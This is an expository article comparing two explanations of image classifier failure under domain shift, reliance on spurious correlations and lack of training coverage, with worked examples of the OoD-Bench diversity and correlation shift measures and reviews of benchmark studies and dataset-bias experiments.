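# Bias-fitting and missing data as explanations of image classifier failure under domain shift

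## What domain shift is, and two explanations of the failure

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list: cow or camel, tumour or healthy tissue, bobcat or coyote. Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train the network on images that people have labelled, using an optimization procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's output mostly agrees with the labels.

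The usual procedure is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Take n training images x_i with labels y_i, and a loss L that is large when the output f(x_i) is far from the label. ERM searches for the f with the smallest average loss over all the images pooled together:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))$$

This formula does not include where a picture came from or which part of it the classifier uses. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mammogram labelled as cancer or benign. The hospital is another attribute of the picture, but the training objective ignores it. If some mark of the hospital helps lower the average loss, ERM does not penalize the classifier for using it.

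Engineers then test the classifier on held-out images, a random part of the collection that they kept out of training. These images therefore come from the same mixture of places, cameras and photographers as the rest. High accuracy on them shows that the classifier has done more than memorize, but it is very little evidence about images from elsewhere, because a rule that exploits a quirk of the collection works just as well on held-out images with the same quirk. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location. Held-out images with the same layout could not reveal this, and the network did very well on them, but it fell to random guessing once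 position no longer matched the label.

A domain is a source or condition of images, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. The target domain is the one on which people test or use the trained classifier, and domain shift is the difference between it and the training data. Accuracy can fall a lot even when the shift looks modest. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, at ten places in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19.06% of animal pictures wrong on other days at the same places and 41.04% wrong at nine new places in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

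### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard example of what might go wrong. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using images in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network does well, but it misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach because it has in effect learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

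Arjovsky and colleagues present this example as a thought experiment. Its factual basis is a small demonstration by Beery and colleagues, who gave a few photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The demonstration doesn't establish why the service failed.

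ERM would leave the landscape rule in place because the rule is right on most training images. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two collections, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Suppose the collections are equally large and camels stand on sand just as often. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is then right on 85% of the pooled training images and about 85% of held-out images from the same pool, but it gets every cow on a beach wrong.

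The animal's shape is a core feature, which means it predicts the label in every domain under consideration. The ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the target domain. Two different causal explanations can account for the classifier's failure on the cow on the beach.

According to the bias-fitting explanation, the training images were adequate for learning to recognize cows by their shape. The network relied on the ground instead because doing so reduced the training loss, which is why it failed.

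Under the under-coverage explanation, the network fails because too few of its training images resembled the new ones. A beach has glare, wet sand and perhaps surf that hides the animal's legs, and the network had no images from which to learn what cows look like under those conditions. It can fail this way even if no regularity in the training set misled it. The purest cases involve a change of medium. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark setting that uses photographs for training and sketches for testing.

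Both explanations can be true of one classifier, and both problems are real. Jeon and colleagues used images with known attributes to build training sets in which one attribute correlated with the label, had some rare values, or lacked some values entirely. Averaged over the methods they compared, the correlation was the hardest to handle, followed by the missing values and then the rare ones. Their correlation was nearly total, with only 1% counterexamples, so the ranking may not hold for weaker correlations. Real-world datasets also tend to combine these problems.

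The shift in the data is distinct from the cause of the failure. Formal measures capture how much a label's relation to a feature changes and how much of the target domain is new, but neither is enough to show what the classifier has learned. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), a study of skin cancer images, reports that unfamiliar patterns in the test images can even reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious features.

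"Bias-fitting" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Most researchers speak of shortcut learning or reliance on spurious correlations. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names under which people have studied the problem. "Bias" here means a regularity in the dataset, such as cows appearing with grass. This differs from the statistical sense, in which an estimator is biased if its expected value differs from the true value, as *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) explains. It also differs from social prejudice, a related notion that *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) likewise separates from its subject.

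### Where the explanations disagree

Either explanation could account for a wrong answer on a beach photograph. Telling them apart requires changing something, such as the data or the model, or looking at more than overall accuracy.

| Change or observation | If bias-fitting is the cause | If under-coverage is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add target-domain images with the correlation intact (camels on beaches, no cows) | No gain for cows on beaches, possibly a loss | Accuracy in the target domain rises |
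| Remove the correlation without adding images | Accuracy rises | No gain, or a loss if images had to go |
| Change the learner and keep the images | Accuracy can rise considerably | Little gain |
| Edit only the spurious feature in a test image | The answer follows the background | The answer mostly stays the same |
| Look at which images fail | Errors gather where the background suggests the wrong label | Errors occur under all labels, most where images are least familiar |

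The two explanations differ most clearly on the effect of adding training images. Under-coverage does not naturally explain a fall in accuracy, since more pictures of beaches should make a classifier better at beaches. Bias-fitting can explain one. If the extra pictures all show camels, sand becomes an even better sign of "camel", and a network that relies on the ground becomes more likely to mislabel a cow on a beach.

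The correlation can also be removed without adding images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, divided the training images into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, which consists of cut-out birds on new backgrounds, mostly water birds on water and land birds on land. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, and from 79.7% to 85.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier had to sort by hair colour. The spread between runs was about one point for Waterbirds and two to four for CelebA, so the CelebA gain is less certain than its size suggests. The result is hard to reconcile with under-coverage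 because balancing removed so many images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 56 in its smallest group, so four balanced groups contain 224 images, under 5% of the original.

Changing the learner is a weaker test of the two explanations than it appears. An ordinary classifier needs to learn only what separates the labels. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used models that learn what the images of each class look like as a whole, including both core and spurious features. They found that this reduces the effect of spurious correlations, as one would expect if the training images already contained the necessary information. But some changes of learner bring in information from outside. A network pretrained on another large image collection has, in a sense, had more images. Jeon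 and colleagues also found that a method that helps against one kind of shift tends to help against the others, even if it was designed for only one. So the success of a remedy for spurious correlations does not prove that a spurious correlation caused the failure.

If a researcher pastes a cow onto sand and the classifier then fails, the cause may be its reliance on the correlation between cows and their usual background, or it may be that the training set contained hardly any pictures of cows on sand. Keeping the background and removing the animal is a more informative test. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep, and an unfamiliar-looking sheep cannot explain that error.

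Cropping is a rougher edit, and its results are mixed. When Beery and colleagues cropped their camera-trap pictures to a box around the animal, for both training and testing, the error fell to 8.14% at the known places and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap between them shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 11, but the relative increase in error rose from 115% to 140%. Background may well explain part of the failure at new places, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it unless the strip of scenery left inside the box strongly affects the classifier.

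*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that large models fitted every training image but still made the most errors on new images from the smallest groups, which were water birds on land and blond men in CelebA. Bias-fitting predicts this pattern, because a model that relies on the background or the person's sex would mislabel these images. But these groups also have the fewest training images, so missing data could also explain the errors.

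### Is a spurious correlation just a shortage?

The overlap between the two explanations in Sagawa and colleagues' result extends beyond the two datasets. The training pictures in the thought experiment fall into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The sizes of these groups fully determine the correlation between animal and ground, and adding enough cows on sand and camels on grass removes it. A critic can therefore say that bias-fitting is a kind of missing data, and that "the network relied on a spurious correlation" is a roundabout way of saying "the training set had too few cows on sand".

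Much of the literature is written as if the critic were right. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, discuss a dataset in which every snowmobile appears with snow, so a classifier may rely on the snow and then have trouble recognizing a snowmobile indoors. They call this sampling bias, meaning that the data over-represent or under-represent some part of the world. Ye and colleagues list limited data and unequal group sizes among the sources of spurious correlations.

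Scarcity can even create such a correlation by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that is present in half of all images regardless of label. The chance that it takes the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n). This is certain with one example, 1 in 16 with five, and about 1 in 1,000 with eleven. Images have many features, so some are likely to match by chance when a class has few examples, although images from other classes rule out many of these as predictors of the rare class. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) likewise finds that a lack of images in rare classes can lead classifiers to rely on shortcuts.

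A training set covers a domain if it contains images from that domain, whatever their labels, but it covers each label-domain combination only if it contains images of every label from every domain. If "on sand" counts as a domain, the cow and camel collection covers it amply, since most of the camel pictures were taken there. The collection also contains plenty of cows, but it lacks cows on sand. In the photograph and sketch example, the training set contains no sketches at all. The simplest under-coverage explanation, that the network could not have learned what the new domain looks like, therefore fits the sketch example well but the sand example poorly.

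A critic who blames missing data can argue that the training set lacks certain combinations of animal and background, and this argument is strong when a combination is entirely absent. If no cow stands on sand and no camel on grass, classifying by shape and classifying by ground give the same answer on every training image. Geirhos and colleagues concede the same about their example of stars and moons, where a network could not infer from the training data which rule its makers intended. But the missing images do not determine which rule the network learns. A learner that favoured shape would not need to see cows on sand, so the missing images cause harm only if the learner favours the ground.

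When the combination is merely rare, its proportion of the training data can change while its number of examples stays the same. Idrissi and colleagues removed images from the other groups but kept all 56 images of water birds on land, and worst-group accuracy rose. If this was a shortage, it was a shortage relative to the other groups, and the critic who points to it is describing the correlation itself.

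Arjovsky and colleagues make the point with a small regression example in which data is unlimited. A quantity X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. The noise in X₁ and in Y has variance σ², and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of Y from the other two gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ²+1). For σ² = 10, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. With enough data, every combination of values appears, but the predictor still relies almost entirely on X₂, so it will fail wherever something other than Y determines X₂. An image classifier is much more complicated than a regression on two numbers.

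So this redescription is always possible, and it is sometimes the better description, especially when a class has only a handful of images. To find out how much it explains in real image data, experiments need to vary the number of images from a domain separately from the correlation within those images, as one experiment with colour and grayscale pictures does.

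## How to measure the two kinds of shift

Varying coverage and correlation separately requires a measure of how much each differs between two sets of images. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed two such measures, diversity shift and correlation shift. ("OoD" stands for "out of distribution", and this Ye is not the one who led the survey of spurious correlations.) Diversity shift occurs when, for example, the test photographs show snow and the training photographs never do. Correlation shift occurs when both sets show grass and sand, but the cows are on grass in one set and on sand in the other.

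It is tempting to match diversity shift with under-coverage and correlation shift with bias-fitting, but the match is looser than it looks.

### The definitions

Ye and colleagues assume that a set of hidden features determines each image. They divide these into causal features, Z₁, on which the label depends, and all the rest, Z₂. Z₁ corresponds to the core features. People label a picture "airplane" regardless of the plane's colour or whether it is flying or parked, so colour and flight belong to Z₂.

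Let p be the distribution of the training images and q that of the test images. A value z of a causal feature has to meet two conditions. It occurs in both datasets, so p(z)·q(z) ≠ 0, and it goes with the labels in the same way in both, so p(y|z) = q(y|z) for every label y. Values in Z₂ break at least one of these conditions. Ye and colleagues sort them by whether both datasets contain them:

$$\mathcal{S}=\{z\in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z)=0\},\qquad \mathcal{T}=\{z\in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z)\neq 0\}$$

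S is the non-shared set and T the shared set. The sorting applies to values and not to whole features, so "grass" can be in T while "snow", another value of the same feature, is in S. The two measures are then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}}\left|p(z)-q(z)\right|dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|dz$$

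Here p(z) is how common the value z is among the training images, and p(y|z) is the share of training images with value z that have the label y. q(z) and q(y|z) are the same quantities for the test images. For a feature with a few separate values, such as the type of ground, the integral is a sum. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues assume that each label is equally common in training and test, which researchers can arrange by reweighting the images, and they acknowledge that other formulas are possible.

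### Cows, camels and snow

Suppose half of the training images show grass and half show sand, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Cows and camels must then be equally common, and p(cow | grass) is 0.95.

In the first test set, the grounds are the same but half of each species stands on each. Both grounds occur in both datasets, so S is empty and diversity shift is 0. On grass, the share of cows has changed from 0.95 to 0.5 and the share of camels from 0.05 to 0.5, a total change of 0.9. The total on sand is also 0.9. The weight for each ground is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so

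$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.9)=0.45$$

If the relation reversed completely, with only 5% of the cows on grass, correlation shift would be 0.90.

If every test image instead shows snow, all three values are in S and T is empty, because the training set has no snow and the test set has no grass or sand. Diversity shift is then ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1, and correlation shift is 0.

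In a mixed case, 36% of the test images show snow, 32% show grass and 32% show sand, with equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. Only snow is in S, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18. Grass and sand each have weight √(0.5 × 0.32) = 0.4, so correlation shift is ½(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.36.

When the test set mixes snow with grass and sand, diversity shift rises towards 0.5, not 1, as the share of snow approaches 100%. It jumps to 1 only when no pictures of grass or sand remain, because those two values then move from T to S. A test set with 99% snow therefore scores 0.495, although it hardly differs in practice from one with 100%.

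Both measures can also be 0 when the training set under-covers some of the test images, which matters more for the dispute about missing data. Suppose that 98% of the training images show grass and 2% show sand, with as many cows as camels on each, and that the test set is half grass and half sand. Both grounds appear in training, and the ground has no relation to the label in either set, so both measures are 0. A classifier might still do badly on sand because it was trained on so few examples of it.

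### Estimating the measures from photographs

In real photographs, the hidden features and their frequencies are unknown, so Ye and colleagues first train a network to predict whether an image came from the training set or the test set. One part of the network condenses the image into eight numbers, and another part uses those numbers and the image's label to make the prediction.

The label is included because correlation shift can be undetectable without it. In the first cow and camel test set, grass is exactly as common as in training, so the ground alone doesn't help identify which set an image came from. An image of a cow on sand probably came from the test set, since such images make up 25% of the test set and 2.5% of the training set. The best possible guesser would still be right only 72.5% of the time, because many images could have come from either set, whereas it would always be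 right if the test images all showed snow.

Ye and colleagues next estimate how common each combination of the eight numbers is. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. They do this for the training images, for the test images, and for each label within each set. A point counts towards S if either overall density is almost zero there, and towards T if both are clearly above zero. They then approximate the integrals by evaluating the functions being integrated at 10,000 random points.

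Ye and colleagues checked the procedure on Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built for their work on invariant risk minimization. Its images are handwritten digits with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9, and a random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images. A classifier that used only shape would be 75% accurate on all three sets, while one that used only colour would be about 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate on the test set.

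To check their estimates of the two shifts, Ye and colleagues used a single training set, with a colour setting of 0.1, and varied the colours in the test set. A test setting of 0.9, which reversed the relation between colour and digit, gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00. At test settings of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated correlation shift fell to 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. If the setting is the share of images whose colour follows a fixed rule, the formula applied to colour alone gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the five test settings. The estimates would then be in the right order but too low, except at 0.1, where both values are 0. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, and nothing else changed, the estimated correlation shift was 0.00 and the diversity shift 0.93.

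General-purpose measures did worse. The earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.08 with the colours reversed and 0.06 with no shift.

### Where real datasets fall

The table shows the estimates for eight datasets and the accuracy of ERM on test images from the other domain. The Terra Incognita images come from four of the camera locations in Beery and colleagues' collection. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the classifier has to tell whether each image contains tumour. PACS and OfficeHome show objects in different image styles, and NICO shows animals and vehicles in different surroundings. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and was made by repeating the original collection procedure.

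| Dataset | Main difference between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7% |
| PACS | Photograph, art, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% |
| Colored MNIST | Which digits are red or green | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% |
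| CelebA | How hair colour goes with sex | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% |
| NICO | Where animals and vehicles appear | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | No deliberate difference | 0.01 | 0.49 | 32.4% |

Ye and colleagues' main observation about the field was that most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. This mattered because researchers had been testing methods on one kind and drawing conclusions about domain shift in general.

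The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than the side on which a dataset falls. Camelyon17's estimate of 1.07 ± 0.80 is above the theoretical maximum of 1. For Colored MNIST, repeated estimates with another network, EfficientNet, ranged from 0.16 to 0.98 depending on the run and the length of training. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between architectures, and Colored MNIST stayed on the correlation side in all these runs.

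For two of the datasets, the published image counts allow the same calculation as for the cows and camels. In NICO's training images, 30 of the 820 pictures on snow show animals, against 90 of 100 in the test set, and the counts for the other three surroundings are equally lopsided. The formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86 for surroundings, while the estimate was 0.24. For CelebA, the counts give 0.44 and the estimate was 0.29. The estimator therefore places NICO slightly below CelebA, although NICO's correlation shift is about twice as large. Snow and forest are probably harder for a network to isolate than a person's sex, and NICO has only 4,080 images in all.

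ImageNet-V2 is the most surprising entry, because nobody deliberately altered a correlation in it. Ye and colleagues think its score of 0.49 partly explains why classifiers do worse on it than on the original test images. They may be right, but ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class. A density fitted to so few images is imprecise, and that imprecision alone could make the two datasets look different.

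A large shift need not be difficult either. Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have the two highest diversity estimates, yet ERM gets 42.6% on Terra Incognita and 94.7% on Camelyon17. Part of this gap arises because Terra Incognita has ten labels and Camelyon17 has two. Ye and colleagues warn against reading the measures as levels of difficulty. In their view, the measures indicate which training methods are more likely to do well.

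### No method wins on both sides

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with fifteen training methods designed for domain shift, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise.

No method beat ERM consistently on both kinds of shift. Three methods had positive totals on diversity shift but negative totals on correlation shift: RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most; MMD, which makes the features of different domains statistically alike; and SagNet, which discourages reliance on style. VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between training domains, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, had positive totals on correlation shift and negative totals on diversity shift.

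The scores exaggerate how neatly the methods divide between the two kinds of shift. SagNet earned a point on PACS for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, because ERM's error margin there was ±0.0. VREx and GroupDRO had positive totals on correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST. The evidence is much stronger that ERM is hard to beat than that particular methods suit particular shifts.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) clearly outperformed ERM on Colored MNIST, but not on NICO or CelebA. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. On Colored MNIST, it reached 60.2% accuracy against 29.9% for ERM. ERM scored below the 50% expected from guessing, as happens when a classifier follows colour and the link between colour and label reverses at test time. IRM still fell well short of the 75% available from shape, and Ye and colleagues chose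 the settings for every method on this dataset using labelled images from the test domain, which a user would not normally have. On NICO, IRM's 73.3% was not clearly different from ERM's 72.1%, given uncertainties of about two points. On CelebA, IRM did worse than ERM, with 85.4% against 87.2%.

### Three shifts instead of two

Wiles and colleagues developed a similar scheme at about the same time, with three kinds of shift but no formula for measuring their size. They describe images by attributes, one of which is the label, and assume that every combination of attributes is equally common in the test set. In a spurious correlation, the label and another attribute are correlated in training. In low-data drift, some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in the test set. In unseen data shift, some values never appear in training, but at least two others do, which gives a model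 a chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter.

The scheme comes from splitting the probability of a label into two factors:

$$p(\text{label})=\sum_{a}p(\text{label}\mid a)\,p(a)$$

where a runs over the values of the other attribute. A spurious correlation changes the first factor, and the other two shifts change the second. Ye and colleagues call this scheme very similar to their own. It is, except that low-data drift has no counterpart in their measures, as the example with 2% sand illustrates. Since under-coverage means too few images as well as none, the three-way scheme fits the question better.

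Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets. Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN worked best on average. This network learned to change an attribute other than the label, such as colour, while leaving the rest of the image alone, and so could produce the missing combinations. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best under low-data drift, and pretraining and standard image augmentation (random changes such as cropping and flipping) worked best under unseen data shift. But the ranking varied with the dataset. Pretraining did not always help on Camelyon17 or on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17, where the colour of the cells may carry information.

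In their experiments on dSprites, a dataset of coloured hearts, squares and ellipses, methods differed widely when the classifier had to name the shape and one colour was missing from training, but every method was close to perfect when it had to name the colour and a shape was missing. A shift to an entirely new attribute value can therefore be harmless, presumably because using that attribute did not help the network during training.

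The kind of shift in Camelyon17 depends on how its images are split. Ye and colleagues' table lists it as a diversity shift dataset because the usual split keeps some hospitals out of training. Wiles and colleagues used that split for unseen data shift, but they also divided the same images in two other ways. To create a spurious correlation, they arranged the training set so that nearly all images from a given hospital had the same label, tumour or no tumour. They always included at least one image that broke the pattern, reasoning that the correct label would otherwise be ill-defined. To create low-data drift, they kept only a few images from certain hospitals.

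Jeon and colleagues, who ranked spurious correlation first among the three shifts, also tested every combination of them. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. A pair might have hair colour correlated with the label and only straight-haired faces in the training set. Combining low-data drift with unseen data was harder than either alone. Adding one or both of them to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy, and a spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two together.

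Adding another shift may barely lower accuracy because a classifier that has settled on a spurious feature ignores most other features, so changes in them no longer matter. Accuracy may also have had little room to fall. On a test set where every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common, a classifier that follows the spurious feature completely is right on half of the images if there are two labels and a third if there are three, and another shift cannot easily push accuracy lower.

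The small training sets are a more serious problem because they make it harder to separate correlation from scarcity. In the correlated case, Jeon and colleagues' main comparison of the shifts used 1,091 training images from dSprites and 227 from CelebA. If 1% of those are counterexamples, dSprites has about eleven and CelebA about two. This lends support to attributing spurious correlations to missing data, since hardly any learner could get a reliable picture of a group from two photographs. Repeating the experiment with up to 340 CelebA images produced a similar overall trend but added only one more counterexample.

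General remedies worked best in this study. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of a standard network, ResNet18, from 62.4% to 81.5% on the datasets with controlled shifts, and augmentation helped even when there was no shift. Models trained on images and text from many sources, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, averaged 82% on these datasets without further training, but only 32% on animal, satellite and tissue images. After further training on the specialized images, LLaVA-1.5 went from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam and from 51.1% to 95.3% on Camelyon17. Lack of exposure to such images is an obvious explanation for the low initial scores, although the further training also taught the model which labels to choose from.

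### What the measures leave out

Neither measure uses the classifier whose failure needs explaining. Ye and colleagues base their estimates on a network they train to recognize where an image came from, and an animal classifier may use quite different features.

By direct calculation, the correlation shift is larger in NICO than in Colored MNIST (0.86 against 0.75, with the two training sets pooled), but it did much less damage. A classifier that followed only the surroundings would get 10% on NICO's test set, because nine in ten animals and vehicles there appear where the other kind usually appeared in training. A classifier that followed only colour would also get 10% on Colored MNIST. ERM got 72.1% on NICO and 29.9% on Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST's training images, colour predicts the label better than shape does, whereas in NICO the surroundings don't predict the label better than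 the animals and vehicles themselves do.

*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* makes a more controlled comparison by placing a small coloured square at the edge of each training image, with the colour matching the label in 52% to 80% of cases. At 60%, the formula gives a correlation shift of only 0.10 against a test set with random colours, yet the classifiers still used the squares. As the training correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose steadily when the test colours followed the training pattern and fell steadily when the same colours did not follow it. The strength of the correlation made little difference when the test images had no squares or had squares in new colours. The slope of performance against correlation strength was 0.13 and 0.14 in those two cases, compared with 1.17 when the colours followed the training pattern.

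Measured on the squares alone, a test set without them has a diversity shift of 1, because every training image has a square. This is the largest possible shift, yet it did almost no damage, while a correlation shift close to zero had a visible effect. The classifiers had evidently also learned core features, which they could use when the squares were missing. Finding out which features a given classifier uses requires testing the classifier itself, for example by editing its input images.

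Diversity shift also doesn't rule out bias-fitting. The classifier that learned "green means cow, beige means camel" fails on the test set full of snow because it relied on the ground. Yet correlation shift is 0, because the training images contain no snow whose relation to the label could change. The same problem arises in Terra Incognita, where each camera has its own fixed background, so new locations bring new backgrounds almost by definition. Correlation shift there is 0.00, but a classifier could still have learned which species go with which background at the old locations.

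Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the problem affects a whole family of measures. Earlier theory compares the probability of a label given an image in training with the same probability in the test. For an image of a kind that never occurs in training, the first probability can be any number at all, so the comparison has no definite value. Ye and colleagues avoid this by computing correlation shift only over T. Chen and Xia instead pair training images with test images using optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest overall way to match two sets of points. They define one shift by the total distance between the pairs and the other by how much the labels within pairs differ. Both are then defined even if the two sets do not overlap, and together they give an upper limit on the error in the target domain:

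$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{Cov}} + L_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{Cpt}}$$

Here ε_S and ε_T are the errors on the training and target domains, S_Cov is the shift in the images, and S_Cpt is the shift in the labels. The constant L_h limits how fast the classifier's output can change, L′_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with that output, and L_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with the true label.

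In experiments on Colored MNIST and PACS, Chen and Xia measured distances between the trained classifier's features rather than between raw images, so the result depends on the classifier. If its features mostly reflect the ground, a cow on grass may be paired with a camel on snow, which increases the label shift. The upper limit followed the actual error closely on Colored MNIST. On PACS it was much looser but still moved in the same direction as the error. A large label shift is a sign that the features are poor guides to the label in the new domain, but it is not enough to tell whether training encouraged the wrong features or lacked the images needed to learn better ones.

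The remaining gap is that the definitions leave out shift in the core features. Ye and colleagues assume that every value of a core feature occurs in both datasets with the same labels, and both of their integrals cover only the other features. Suppose all the training cows stand side-on to the camera and many of the test cows face it. The classifier then lacks views of the animal itself, which may be the most damaging kind of under-coverage. The estimator cannot correct for this omission, because it cannot distinguish which of its eight numbers describe the cow and which describe the field. If it detected the new views at all, it would count them as diversity shift, along with any new scenery.

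## Which dataset regularities classifiers use

Many of the best-known experiments on dataset bias test only whether a collection contains a regularity of its own, such as an unusual number of beaches, or whether a network can detect that regularity when its task is to tell collections apart. Bias-fitting is a stronger claim, that a classifier trained for another purpose, such as naming animals, bases its answers on the regularity. Suppose every X-ray from one hospital has a letter in the corner, and tumours are equally common at all hospitals. A network can easily learn to recognize the hospital by the letter, but the letter does not help a classifier detect tumours.

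### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros began this line of work in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, to identify which of 12 popular datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. If all 12 datasets had been fair samples of the visual world, it should have done no better than guessing. Torralba and Efros attributed the result to differences in scenes, photographic style and the framing of objects.

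Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-identification game with three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC has 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the web, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where random guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images.

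Liu and He also tried every combination of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four are the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. The differences the network detects therefore seem to depend heavily on the source of the images.

Memorization can't explain how well networks identify which dataset a new image came from. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three artificial datasets of up to 10,000 images each, a network could learn the source of every training image but did no better than guessing on new ones. With the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose as the training set grew, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

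To find out which differences matter, Zeng and colleagues converted the images from the same three datasets into forms that keep only some of the information, and trained a new network on each form.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
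| Map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by another network | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour for the whole image | 48.5% |

Nearly every kind of information helps classifiers tell the datasets apart, and the kinds clearly overlap. For example, YFCC images are darker and show more outdoor scenes, while DataComp has many images of single products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because DataComp's creators kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one central object.

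### Subject matter or image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of this accuracy depends little on what the pictures show. The datasets differ in the original size of their images. Engineers resize every image to the same dimensions before training, but resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. These traces could explain how a tiny network beats people by such a wide margin.

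Liu and He tried to rule out low-level traces by changing colours, adding noise, blurring the images or reducing their resolution. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, except when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, which lowered it to 68.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes disrupt compression and colour traces but leave many resizing traces intact.

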